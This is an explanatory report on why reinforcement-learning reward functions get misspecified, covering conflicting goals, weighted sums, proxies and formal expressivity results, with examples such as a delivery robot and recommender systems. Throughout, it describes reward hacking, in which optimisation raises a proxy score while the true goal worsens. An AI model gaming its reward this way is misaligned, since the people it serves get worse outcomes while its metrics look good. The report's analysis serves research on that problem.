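# Conflicting goals in real-world tasks and how they lead to misspecified reward functions

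## Background: rewards, policies and the argument in brief

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the reward function that designers give a reinforcement learning system and what people want from the task. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and changes its behaviour to score higher. The score stands in for the purpose of the task. If the score doesn't match that purpose, training can produce a system that scores well but does the job badly, and further training may make it do the job even worse.

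Some mismatches come from programming errors. Another explanation is that the tasks have conflicting goals, and the designers of a reinforcement learning system have to express all of them in one number. A city managing its traffic wants both short journeys and low emissions. A patient with diabetes wants protection from dangerously low blood sugar, and may also need a treatment she can afford. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) gave this explanation at the start of *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, an experimental study.

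### States, actions, policies and returns

The owner of a small wheeled robot that carries parcels along city pavements might want it to be fast, careful around pedestrians and cheap to run. Each thing that people want from a task is called a goal or, in technical terms, a desideratum.

At any moment the robot is in some state, which includes its position, its battery charge and the people its cameras detect. It then takes an action, such as speeding up, braking or turning into a side street. A policy is a rule that, for each state, either picks an action or assigns probabilities to the possible actions. After each action the robot's software receives a reward, a single number computed by a reward function that the designers wrote beforehand.

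One reward says little about a whole trip, since a burst of speed can earn points now and leave the battery flat later. Training therefore aims at the return, the total reward collected over a run. Designers usually discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay, so that with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value. Returns also vary with luck (the weather, the crowds), so the usual measure of a policy π is its expected return, the average over everything that might happen:

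J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. J gives every policy a number, so a reward function ranks all possible policies from best to worst. The rest of the argument is about this ranking. Doubling every reward doubles every J, so the ranking stays the same.

Optimisation is the search for policies with a higher J, and it need not find the best one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses the word for any search process that produces a sequence of candidate policies and tends to move towards higher reward. This describes training in practice fairly well.

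### True reward, proxy reward, misspecification and hacking

Suppose the robot's owner, after some thought, would count each minute of a trip as a loss of 1 point, each euro of electricity as a loss of 10, and each pedestrian who has to jump out of the way as a loss of 20. A reward function with these numbers is the true reward, because it ranks the robot's behaviour as the owner would.

However, the robot has no sensor for startled pedestrians, only a bumper switch that registers contact. The designers therefore keep the penalties for time and electricity and subtract 20 points for each registered contact. Training optimises this second function, the proxy reward, instead of the true reward. The table compares three policies under both functions, using invented figures for an average trip and no discounting.

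| Policy | Minutes | Electricity | Pedestrians forced aside | Bumper contacts | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 30 | €0.40 | 0 | 0 | −34 | −34 |
| Brisk | 20 | €0.50 | 0.1 | 0 | −27 | −25 |
| Rushed | 15 | €0.80 | 1 | 0.05 | −43 | −24 |

The owner would rank the brisk policy first and the rushed policy last, but the proxy ranks the rushed policy first. A proxy is misspecified when it changes which behaviour ranks higher. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the term in nearly the same way, as a proxy's failure to preserve the preference ordering that the true reward induces. Misspecification is thus a relation between two reward functions, so the delivery robot's proxy is misspecified even before the robot moves.

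Optimisation may then lead to reward hacking, in which the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls. Suppose training starts from the cautious policy and finds the brisk one. The proxy return rises by 9 points and the true return by 7, so an engineer who watches only the proxy has good reason to be pleased. Training then finds the rushed policy, which raises the proxy return by 1 more point but lowers the true return by 16. Skalse and colleagues point to plots of this general shape in earlier experiments, where both rewards rise together for a time and then the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps rising.

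Misspecification can occur without reward hacking. Training might stop at the brisk policy, or the algorithm might be too weak to find the rushed one. A proxy can also leave something out without making harm possible. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values each clean room at 1 point. If the proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom but nothing for the kitchen, it ignores a room the owner values, yet switching to a set of rooms with a higher proxy reward never lowers the true reward. If the proxy gives a point only for the attic, such a switch can lower the true reward. Cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms on the proxy (1 against 0) but lower on the true reward (1 against 2). Of the nine flawed proxies that Pan and colleagues built for their experiments, five led to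 a fall in the true reward.

Reward hacking requires a misspecified reward. If a proxy reward ranks every pair of policies the same way the true reward does, switching policies cannot raise one reward and lower the other.

Skalse and colleagues call a pair of reward functions "hackable" if there are two policies, π and π′, where one function ranks π higher and the other ranks π′ higher. Despite its name, hackability is a relation between reward functions, and it belongs with misspecification. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, knowing that a pair is hackable does not tell us whether the policy that training produces will be beneficial or harmful. Terminology in the wider literature is even looser, and Wang and colleagues list reward gaming, reward overoptimisation and specification gaming among the synonyms and close relatives of reward hacking.

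### The argument in four steps

The argument rests on a claim by Pan and colleagues: "Reward misspecifications occur because real-world tasks have numerous, often conflicting desiderata." They add that, in practice, designers fall back on a proxy that is easier to measure or optimise than the true reward. Together with the paper's experiments, this reasoning forms an argument in four steps.

1. Practical tasks have many goals, and these often conflict.
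2. A reinforcement learning agent needs a single number to maximise, so its designers must fix the trade-offs between the goals in advance.
3. Designers therefore reward a proxy that is easier to measure or to optimise than what people want.
4. Optimisation exploits the difference between the proxy and the true reward.

The table above shows the conflict in a small way. The rushed policy is the fastest, the cautious policy is the gentlest and the cheapest, and nobody can move from one row to another without giving something up. (Outcomes of this kind, where no goal can improve unless another gets worse, make up what economists and engineers call a Pareto front.)

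Pan and colleagues take the single-number reward from the standard form of reinforcement learning, which defines reward that way, and do not explain why one number is needed. The standard form rests on the "reward hypothesis", the idea that all goals and purposes can be well thought of as the maximisation of a reward signal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts this hypothesis among the dogmas that have shaped the field. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) derives the conditions under which it holds, and separates the designer, who holds the preferences, from the agent, which maximises the reward. That separation matters for the delivery robot because its owner can weigh a late parcel against a frightened child when the occasion arises, while the robot has only the relative weights that somebody wrote down months earlier.

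Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, describe substituting a proxy as a routine stage of design. Fundamental objectives are typically not directly measurable, they write, so a designer has to find measurable variables that stand in for them. In their driving example, "minimise time" becomes the length of the trip in seconds, "minimise cost" becomes dollars spent, and "minimise collisions" becomes peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). The first two translations lose little. The third loses more, because a vehicle can run smoothly and still frighten the people it passes. A delivery robot whose care was measured by an accelerometer would have the same defect. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a more general reason for using proxies, which is that the true reward is "too complex to codify exactly". Designers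 do not choose proxies carelessly. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that they choose ones that seem to track the true objective under some ordinary range of behaviour. At walking pace, for example, bumper contacts might be a good sign of how a robot treats pedestrians.

Optimisation "exploits" the difference only in a figurative sense. The training process does not represent the owner's intention, so it cannot set out to defeat it. The search keeps whatever behaviour scores higher, even when that behaviour is bad. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes a case similar to the delivery robot, in which a drone rewarded for providing coverage hovers near its users and drains its battery to a dangerous level. The designers presumably cared about the battery, but the reward they implemented gave it too little weight or left it out.

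*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) had already distinguished the "proxy reward" from the "true reward", on the premise that system designers will not solve the design problem perfectly. Pan and colleagues added a reason why designers would go wrong so regularly, and others have adopted it. *Reward Design with Language Models* (2023), for example, cites them for the view that reward design is hard because tasks often have conflicting objectives that a human must trade off.

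It is unclear how much reward misspecification is due to conflicting goals. Pan and colleagues' first illustration is a recommender system meant to serve its users' subjective well-being. Well-being is difficult to measure, so engineers use clicks or viewing time instead. This difficulty would remain even if well-being were the only goal. A task with three conflicting goals would also give a correct reward function if all three were measurable and everybody agreed on their weights. Conflict and poor measurement are therefore separate sources of error, and the argument needs to explain how they combine. One plausible account is that every additional goal adds another weight to get wrong and another quantity to measure badly.

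The next section examines the conflict between goals and their reduction to one number (steps 1 and 2). The section after that covers the choice of proxies (step 3), and the theorems and experiments on optimisation (step 4) follow. The report then tests the whole argument on healthcare, economics and robotics, the three fields that Pan and colleagues name as applications, and on language models trained on several rewards. The section on ways to specify objectives looks for ways to fix steps 2 and 3, and the last section examines the causal claim in the word "because".

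### The true reward as an idealisation

All of these definitions depend on a true reward, which nobody has ever written down for a real-world task. In experiments, researchers write a stand-in for the true reward themselves and train the agent on a different reward. They can then measure hacking, but only against a standard they chose. In one of the simulations by Pan and colleagues, an agent gives insulin to a patient with diabetes. The proxy is a measure of health risk from the medical literature, and the true reward is the expected cost of treatment, because a poorer patient may choose the cheapest plan over the safest. A richer patient might well consider health risk the true reward and cost the proxy.

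People also disagree in ways that an average rating can hide. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) examines datasets in which several people rated the same answers, and finds that the ratings often fall into polarised groups, so their mean may not match anyone's opinion.

Even one person may have no settled ranking of conflicting goals. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives the example of someone choosing between a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and a country with material security but no political freedom. That person may be unable to rank the two, which need not be a failure of reasoning, and the paper cites experiments that found such incomplete preferences. A reward function assigns each option a number, so it must either rank one above the other or treat them as equal. On the paper's view, people construct their preferences from reasons and values as they go,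 so the complete ranking a designer asks for may not exist yet.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) observes that using the same method to learn a person's reward function at different times may well produce different functions. It questions whether a person has one "true reward function", and argues that nobody could find it in practice anyway, because that would require either a method that corrects for every bias in people's feedback or people whose feedback has no bias. The paper still uses the idea in part of its discussion as a useful abstraction.

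That attitude seems right, provided that one says whose judgement is being used. A reward function is then misspecified relative to a person or group at a given time, and people can often agree that it is misspecified even when they disagree a good deal about what matters. Suppose the delivery robot's neighbours disagree about how many minutes of delay are worth accepting to spare one pedestrian a fright. On the figures in the table, everyone whose number is above about 2.2 prefers the brisk policy to the rushed one, so the proxy ranks those two policies wrongly for all of them. They prefer the cautious policy to the brisk one only if their number exceeds 90. Neighbours split between 5 minutes and 50 can therefore agree that the reward function is misspecified without agreeing on the true one. If the split is between 50 and 150, they can still agree on that, but they disagree about which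 policy the robot should follow, and a designer who chooses any particular weight sides with one group.

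## Conflicting goals and the single reward number

Two goals conflict when getting more of one means accepting less of the other. The most common reason is that both use the same limited resource. The delivery robot has one battery, so charge used for speed can't be used for a longer route through quiet streets. Waiting for pedestrians leaves less time to deliver the parcel, and buying a better camera leaves less money for repairs. Tracking every passer-by also uses processing capacity that the robot needs to plan its route.

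Conflict also arises between people. The robot's owner loses money on late parcels, while the pedestrians it frightens get nothing in return. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) argues that any decision affecting several stakeholders involves several objectives. Its example is a self-driving car, which has to limit travel time, energy use and the expected harm to its occupants, other people, animals and property. The paper adds that the engineers who build such a car are most likely not ethicists or legal experts, and may not be the ones responsible for it once it is on the road.

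Goals can also conflict over time. Running the motor hard delivers today's parcel sooner but wears out a battery that next year's parcels will need. Discounting applies the same factor γ to every goal, but people may want different rates for different goals. Suppose the designers want to discount speed by a factor of 0.5 per step and safety by 0.9. Judged from the start of the run, the importance of speed relative to safety falls to about a tenth of its initial value after four steps ((0.5/0.9)⁴). The best action in a given state then depends on how long the run has lasted. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, cite a proof by Pitis and colleagues that a sum of rewards with different discount rates may require a policy that changes over time. An ordinary reward function therefore cannot always express such a sum.

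### Pareto dominance and the Pareto front

A policy Pareto-dominates another if it does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. The robot's brisk policy takes 20 minutes, uses €0.50 of electricity and forces 0.1 pedestrians aside. It dominates any policy that takes 25 minutes, uses €0.60 of electricity and forces 0.2 pedestrians aside, and nobody who cares only about these quantities has a reason to choose the dominated policy. The Pareto front consists of the outcomes that no available policy dominates. If the robot's three policies are the only ones available, all three lie on the front. Designers can discard dominated policies without deciding how important each goal is relative to the others, but they have to decide that to choose among the rest.

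Conflict therefore matters more than the number of goals. Suppose one policy π* is best on every goal, so that Jᵢ(π*) ≥ Jᵢ(π) for each goal i and every other policy π. Multiplying each inequality by a positive weight wᵢ and adding them up gives

Σ wᵢJᵢ(π*) ≥ Σ wᵢJᵢ(π)

If one policy, π*, is best on every goal, any positive weights will rank it first, however many goals there are. For example, if the canal path is shorter, flatter and emptier than the high street, the robot's designers don't need to know how many minutes of travel time it is worth spending to avoid frightening a pedestrian. Careless weights could still cause problems if training stopped early, because they affect how the other policies rank. The word "conflicting" therefore matters more than "numerous" in Pan and colleagues' claim.

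Better technology can improve results on every goal without removing the trade-offs between them. With a better battery and camera, the robot might manage the trip in 18 minutes for €0.45 while forcing 0.05 pedestrians aside, which dominates the old brisk policy. The whole front has moved outward, but the new robot still faces trade-offs along it, because its designers can use the better battery for more speed or for a gentler route. The conflict disappears only if one policy is best on every goal. That can happen with particular goals, especially when one has a best possible value, such as zero pedestrians forced aside, but it seems unlikely as long as the goals depend on the same limited resources.

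New technology may change which goal a fixed set of weights favours. For example, a machine might divide its effort between two goals, with scores x and y that always add up to 10, and receive a reward of x + 1.1y. The best policy puts all the effort into y, which earns a reward of 11, compared with 10 for x. If an upgrade then doubles the points that effort yields on x and leaves y unchanged, putting all the effort into x earns 20. The best policy now does that, and y drops from 10 to 0. This is the right result if people value a point of y at 1.1 points of x however much of each they have. But if the designers chose 1.1 because it produced sensible behaviour on the old hardware, the upgrade has turned a harmless error in the weight into a serious one.

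### Weights as exchange rates

Scalarisation means combining several goals into one number. Its most common form is the weighted sum:

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

Averaging and discounting both preserve addition, so the expected return of the combined reward is the same weighted sum of the separate expected returns. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) notes that a linearly scalarised problem with fixed weights is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning on the combined reward. Engineers can therefore use any standard algorithm unchanged, which presumably explains much of the method's popularity.

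The ratio of two weights is an exchange rate between goals. By the robot owner's numbers, one pedestrian forced aside is worth 20 minutes or €2. This rate is the same in every situation. The tenth pedestrian forced aside on a trip lowers the reward as much as the first, and saving 20 minutes makes up for one whether the parcel is early or already three hours late. Few people make trade-offs at such a constant rate. The rate also depends on the units. If somebody switches the robot's timer from minutes to seconds without changing the weight, time unintentionally becomes 60 times as important.

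*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes a weight that researchers deliberately chose as an exchange rate when training search agents, which retrieve documents to answer questions. The combined reward is the answer's F1 score (a measure of how well it matches a reference answer) plus 0.25 times a score for retrieval progress. Both scores run from 0 to 1, so full retrieval progress is worth a quarter as much as a perfect answer, and an answer with an F1 of 1 always outranks one with an F1 of 0. The bonus can reverse the order when F1 scores are closer. For example, an answer that scores 0.6 with no retrieval progress earns 0.6, while one that scores 0.5 with full progress earns 0.75. Before training on the combined reward, and without looking at evaluation results, the researchers tried several coefficients on saved runs (3,840 in the main sample) and counted how often the bonus reversed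 the order of two answers with unequal F1 scores.

A goal with a large weight in the reward may still have little influence. If every answer a language model produces gets the same safety score, safety has no effect on which answer gets the highest reward, whatever its weight. A goal whose scores vary widely can outweigh the others. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), a survey of training methods for language models, reports that methods with several objectives combine them into a calibrated weighted sum, and that they all have difficulty keeping one component from dominating the gradient (the direction in which training adjusts the model).

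### What a wrong weight costs

How much harm a wrong weight does depends on the shape of the front. If people value two goals with scores x and y equally, the true return is x + y. If the front is the quarter-circle x² + y² = 100, the best point is (7.07, 7.07), with a total of 14.1. A designer who gives x twice the weight of y maximises 2x + y instead and gets (8.94, 4.47), with a total of 13.4, about 5% less. A 10% error in the weight would lower the total by only about 0.1%. Because the front bends, a small change in the weights moves the chosen point only slightly, and a slight move away from the best point hardly changes the total. The factor-of-two error matters more to anyone who cares mainly about y, which falls by more than a third.

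On a straight front, by contrast, a small error in the weights can move the best point from one end to the other. Let x + y = 10, and let the true weights be 1 for x and 1.02 for y. The best point is then (0, 10), with a true return of 10.2. If the designer sets the weight of y to 0.99, an error of about 3%, the best point under the proxy is (10, 0). The best point jumps rather than moving gradually because, except in an exact tie, a weighted sum on a straight front is always highest at one end.

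Measured by the true weights, the loss is only 2%, because nearly equal weights make the two ends nearly equally good. This assumes that a weighted sum correctly describes what people want. It does not describe someone who would be unhappy to get nothing of one goal, and for that person the flip is far worse than a 2% loss. Designers also seldom know beforehand which kind of front they face, because tracing it usually requires training policies under many different weights.

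### Outcomes that no weights select

Some points on a Pareto front are not optimal under any weighted sum of the goals. Suppose policy A scores (10, 0) on two goals, policy B scores (0, 10) and policy C scores (4, 4). C lies on the front, since A does worse on the second goal and B does worse on the first. If the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1, C earns 4, A earns 10w₁ and B earns 10w₂. Either A or B therefore earns at least 5, so C never has the highest reward. Vamplew and colleagues state more generally that a front may have concave regions (dents) and that no linear weighting favours the solutions in them.

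Whether this is a real loss depends on whether people care only about averages or also about individual runs. A policy that tosses a coin before each run, and follows A on heads and B on tails, averages (5, 5), which beats C on both goals. If only averages matter, C isn't needed. But every run of the coin-toss policy leaves one goal at zero. The owner of a thousand delivery robots may accept that, but a patient who will have one course of treatment probably won't.

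A single number can favour C if it depends on the whole run. Suppose the agent's only reward comes at the end of the run and equals the lower of the two scores. C then earns 4, and A, B and the coin toss all earn 0. But standard reward functions are Markovian, meaning that the reward at each step depends only on the current state and action. Designers can get round this by adding running totals to the state, although the agent then has many more states to learn about.

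Attitudes to risk are also hard to capture in a single reward. Many people would take a guaranteed 5 points over an even chance of 11 points or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this by applying a concave function to the total, so that each additional point counts for less. Skalse and Abate prove that, when γ is at least 0.5, no Markovian reward can reproduce such a transformation over all conceivable runs; it can only rescale the total and add a constant. They note that exceptions exist if one considers only the runs possible in a particular environment, such as one shaped like a tree, where the final state reveals the whole path to it. But building such a reward takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward would not produce the same behaviour anywhere else.

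### Skalse and Abate's theorem

Skalse and Abate show that, for a large class of problems, no other scalar, Markovian reward function can capture what a weighted sum misses. They start with k reward functions, one for each goal, which give each policy the expected returns J₁ to Jₖ. A multi-objective rule uses these returns to rank all policies, including randomised ones. If no weighted sum of the k rewards produces the same ranking, then no scalar, Markovian reward function can produce it in the same environment with the same discount factor.

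The proof rests on a simple way of describing policies. For each combination of state and action, one can work out how often a policy is expected to use it, with later uses discounted. The expected return is the reward for each combination multiplied by this number, summed over all combinations, so every return is a linear function of the same list of numbers. Now suppose that a single reward with return J reproduces the rule's ranking. Two policies with the same scores on all k goals must tie under the rule, and so they must have the same J. But if a linear quantity can't change while k other linear quantities stay fixed, it must be a weighted sum of them. (The technical part of the proof extends this from the lists that policies can produce to the whole surrounding space.)

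Because expected return is linear, a policy that tosses a coin to choose between two others has a return halfway between theirs under any scalar reward, so it can never rank above both. Several reasonable rules require it to rank above both, so no scalar reward can express them.

One rule ranks policies by their lowest score on any goal. A and B from the last example each have a lowest score of 0, while the coin toss between them averages 5 on each goal, so its lowest score is 5. The rule ranks the coin toss above both A and B, which no scalar, Markovian reward can do. The same thing happens if the rule counts how many goals reach a threshold of 5, because A and B each reach it on one goal and the coin toss reaches it on both.

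Another kind of rule maximises one goal subject to a limit on another. Suppose the robot's owner wants to lose as few points as possible for time and electricity, using only policies that force aside no more than 0.05 pedestrians on an average trip. The cautious policy loses 34 points and forces nobody aside, while the brisk one loses 25 points but breaks the limit by forcing aside 0.1 pedestrians per trip. Following each on half of the trips loses 29.5 points on average and meets the limit exactly, so the owner would rank this mixture above both. No penalty per pedestrian produces that ranking. The brisk policy scores higher than the cautious one at any penalty below 90 points and lower at any penalty above 90. At exactly 90, the two policies and every mixture of them tie, including mixtures that break the limit.

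Lexicographic rules, which rank goals as a dictionary orders words, fail for a different reason. An owner with such a rule compares policies on safety first and considers speed only to break ties. Giving safety a weight of a million does not reproduce this rule exactly. Among randomised policies, the difference in safety can be arbitrarily small while one policy is still ten minutes faster, and at some point the ten minutes will outweigh the weighted difference in safety. In practice, a large weight may be a good enough approximation. Skalse and Abate accept that suitable weights can approximate a lexicographic rule, given some prior knowledge of the highest possible returns. It is also doubtful that many people hold such a preference literally, since an owner who would accept no additional risk for any gain in speed might have to leave the robot unused.

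The theorem has exceptions. A scalar reward can express the worst-goal rule if the same goal always has the lowest score, and it can express a threshold rule if every policy meets the thresholds or none does. It can express a lexicographic rule if the goals that make any difference all rank policies in the same order or in exactly reversed order. Each of these conditions leaves only one ranking of policies to express, or none.

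Skalse and Abate compare their result to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi considered a group of people, each with a utility function over a finite set of outcomes, and a utility function for the group as a whole. He assumed that whenever every member gets the same expected utility from two lotteries over these outcomes, the group does too. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. In Skalse and Abate's theorem, goals take the place of people and runs take the place of outcomes. Generalising Harsanyi's theorem took some work because the number of possible runs may be infinite and a policy can produce only some of the lotteries over them.

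The comparison also suggests why choosing weights can be so contentious. If each goal belongs to a different person, the designer decides how much each person counts by setting the weights. Harsanyi's theorem does not specify these weights, and critics of utilitarianism have long objected to adding up people's welfare at all. Someone who gives priority to whoever is worst off wants something like the worst-goal rule, which no scalar, Markovian reward can express except in the special case above.

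### What it means to express a task

All this depends on treating a task as a ranking of policies. If a task means only that a certain policy should be optimal, the difficulty largely disappears. Any policy that always chooses the same action in the same state is optimal under a reward of 0 for that action and −1 for every other action. So policy C, which no weighting of the two goals would select, can be optimal under some reward if it is a policy of this kind.

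This is less useful than it sounds, because to write such a reward the designer has to know the right action in every state, which leaves little for the agent to discover. Skalse and Abate give another reason for preferring rankings. In a complex environment, training rarely finds the optimal policy, so a reward function also needs to rank the imperfect policies that training might produce. The robot in the first section is an example, since engineers have to choose between policies that are all flawed.

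Even under the weaker definition, Markovian rewards cannot express some tasks. No Markovian reward can express "always go in the same direction" if any direction will do, because a policy that mixes the actions of two optimal policies must also be optimal. A Markovian reward also cannot make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) distinguishes three ways to define a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, or a partial ordering of runs. According to Skalse and Abate, the paper shows that each of these classes contains tasks that no Markovian reward can express.

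Rewards with several components can express more than a single number can. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, there is a multidimensional reward that characterises it. But there may be no universally best way to write down an objective. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that formulas in linear temporal logic (a formal language for statements about sequences of events) can produce some orderings of policies that Markovian rewards cannot, and vice versa.

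### The dispute over scalar reward

These technical questions became a public dispute in 2021. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. For example, a squirrel that minimises hunger needs perception to identify nuts, memory to find the ones it has buried and some social skill to mislead thieves. In a rich enough world, they argued, even a reward for collecting round pebbles might lead an agent to develop tools and found companies. They treated reward as a single number and wrote that it can represent weighted combinations of objectives as well as risk-averse preferences. They regarded multi-objective learning as a specialised variant whose solutions do not usually generalise.

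Vamplew and colleagues replied that this gets the relation between the two backwards. A single reward is a list of rewards with one entry, so methods for lists also work for single rewards, but not the reverse. Weighted sums miss the concave parts of the Pareto front. An agent that has learned about each goal separately can switch to a new trade-off almost at once when priorities change, while an agent that sees only the total can't adapt quickly. They also argued that animals have separate drives for food, water and avoiding pain, and that how the brain trades these off changes with circumstances, since food is worth more to a hungry animal.

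The biological argument is weaker than it looks, because a scalar reward may depend on the animal's state. Hunger is part of that state, so the reward can give food a higher value when the animal is hungry. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), who are critics of scalar reward, make this point in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*. They write that having many drives does not refute the reward hypothesis, because a fixed function can combine the drives and the state can include any weights that depend on context. Vamplew and colleagues also grant that evolution optimises a single objective, reproductive fitness, and has produced creatures with many objectives. They concede that an artificial agent with a scalar reward could conceivably develop its own internal rewards, but think it more practical to build the separate objectives in.

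Their argument from safety is stronger. They compare the pebble collector to the thought experiment of a superintelligent machine that makes paperclips and consumes everything else to do so. They expect that people will usually find it easier to specify several rewards than to design one number that captures every factor. Separate rewards also make mistakes easier to diagnose, because an overseer can see which goal the system sacrificed and what another trade-off would have produced. In one of their examples, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory. A system that has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production could recognise the trade-off as unfamiliar and refer it to a human, or shut down if there is time. These are design arguments, not experimental results, but they seem plausible, and none of them depends on scalar rewards being unable to express the right trade-off.

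To some extent the two papers were answering different questions. Silver and colleagues asked whether abilities would emerge from maximising some reward, and they expected the answer to depend little on which reward it was. In a footnote they distinguished this claim from the reward hypothesis, which concerns whether rewards can represent all goals. The second question is the relevant one for reward misspecification, because an agent could become highly capable by collecting pebbles, as they suggest, and still do nothing that its owners wanted. Skalse and Abate's result on risk implies that the remark by Silver and colleagues about risk-averse preferences holds only if the reward may depend on the history of the run. Silver and colleagues' definition of an environment allows this.

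*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* later proved that a Markovian reward, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, can represent a set of preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two prospects are comparable, even if the verdict is indifference |
| Transitivity | Preferences never run in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which is better |
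| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same event before two prospects only scales the difference between them, by a discount factor that depends on the event |

The paper discusses an autonomous taxi that has to balance safety, timeliness and energy use. The axioms allow a single reward number for such a task. If the people in charge can compare every mixture of outcomes consistently, suitable rewards exist, and the paper gives an efficient procedure for constructing them from those preferences.

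Limits like the one the robot's owner set on frightened pedestrians violate independence. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* demonstrates this with an abstract example, and the same thing happens with the robot. The owner prefers the cautious policy to the brisk one because the brisk one breaks the limit of 0.05. Now suppose that a coin toss assigns the cautious policy to half of the robot's trips, and the owner chooses the policy for the other half. Choosing brisk now gives an average of exactly 0.05, which is within the limit, and it is cheaper, so the owner prefers it. The owner's preference has reversed, although the same cautious trips were added to both options.

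The main remaining dispute is over what to conclude from this. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* infers that constrained problems do not always fit its notion of a goal. On this view the limit is the mistake, and an owner who thought harder would replace it with a trade-off against other aims. Hamidi and Deacon accept the theorem and say that the paper has settled the hypothesis axiomatically, but they draw the opposite lesson. They argue that living things have lethal limits, so a drive such as keeping warm works more like a minimum to meet than a quantity to maximise. They also argue that completeness fails for the products of evolution, because nothing makes grass better or worse than grasshoppers. Their argument about limits seems more relevant to engineering, because regulations and safety standards often take the form of limits, and a designer who has to comply with one can't simply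 replace it with a trade-off.

Critics have not displaced scalar reward. *LEMUR* (2026), which proposes a method for learning several rewards from human feedback, still describes the reward hypothesis as a key premise of modern reinforcement learning, but warns that a single learned reward can conflate distinct criteria. Algorithms that keep the goals separate still need a way to choose between them, because an agent can take only one action at a time. Vamplew and colleagues recommend a scheme in which the system learns good policies for many possible trade-offs and then selects one, and an overseer reviews the outcome and can adjust the choice. People can therefore settle the trade-off after they have seen what each option sacrifices, instead of guessing at the weights before training.

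## Why designers use proxies, and the three ways proxies go wrong

A weighted sum needs a number for every goal, and for many goals nobody can provide one while the agent is training. Pan and colleagues give two reasons for using a proxy, that it is easier to measure and that it is easier to optimise. These reasons are separate, because a company might measure its goal perfectly and still find that an agent learns nothing from the measurement. An agent might also learn quickly from a number that has little to do with the goal.

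### Goals that are hard to measure

Some goals take too long to show results. Training needs a score for every run, and there may be millions of runs, so a city that wants its traffic policy to reduce asthma can't wait years for hospital figures each time. Other goals cost too much to observe. The owner of the delivery robot could interview every pedestrian it passes, but the interviews would cost more than the deliveries. Some goals also have no agreed unit. Comfort, unlike travel time, has none, so two careful passengers may disagree about how much more comfortable one ride was than another.

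All of these difficulties arise for a recommender system (software that picks which videos or posts to show a user) if it is meant to serve people's well-being. The effects of an evening's viewing may appear months later, surveys reach few users, and well-being has no standard unit. By contrast, data on clicks and watch time are available within minutes, for every user, at almost no cost.

There is evidence that more clicks do not always mean greater well-being. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compares recommendations based on what people actually want with those based on what they would ideally want. Its results suggest that people offered a sensational opinion piece are more likely to read it, and enjoy it more, than people offered even-handed reporting. But afterwards they feel their time was less well spent, and they are less willing to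 pay for the service or use it again. A system that maximises clicks would therefore favour the sensational piece, even though this might hurt the company too.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied the feeds of 715 American users of X. They compared each person's stated values, such as tradition or caring, with the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts that people followed matched their stated values moderately well (an average rank correlation of 0.30), but the values that the ranking algorithm amplified among those posts had a correlation of −0.15 with the users' own. Replies may explain this, because people often reply to posts they dislike, and X weights a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted "favourite", even though replies made up only 6.8% of engagement events.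 Epstein and colleagues did not test this mechanism causally, and their replication found a slight positive correlation for Republicans. Stated values are also only a proxy for well-being, though probably a closer one than replies.

### The harms claimed for YouTube

Pan and colleagues write that misspecified proxies led YouTube to overemphasise watch time, which harmed user satisfaction, and to recommend extreme political content. Later research has considerably weakened the claim about political content.

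For that claim they cite a 2020 study by Ribeiro and colleagues of 349 channels and more than 330,000 videos. It found that people who commented on moderately extreme channels were more likely to comment later on "alt-right" ones, and that YouTube recommended alt-right channels alongside the milder ones. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that this method can't separate the algorithm's influence from users' existing preferences. The study's findings were typical at the time. *Systematic review*, a survey of research on YouTube's recommendations, lists seven studies of pathways to extremist content, and six of them implicated the recommender.

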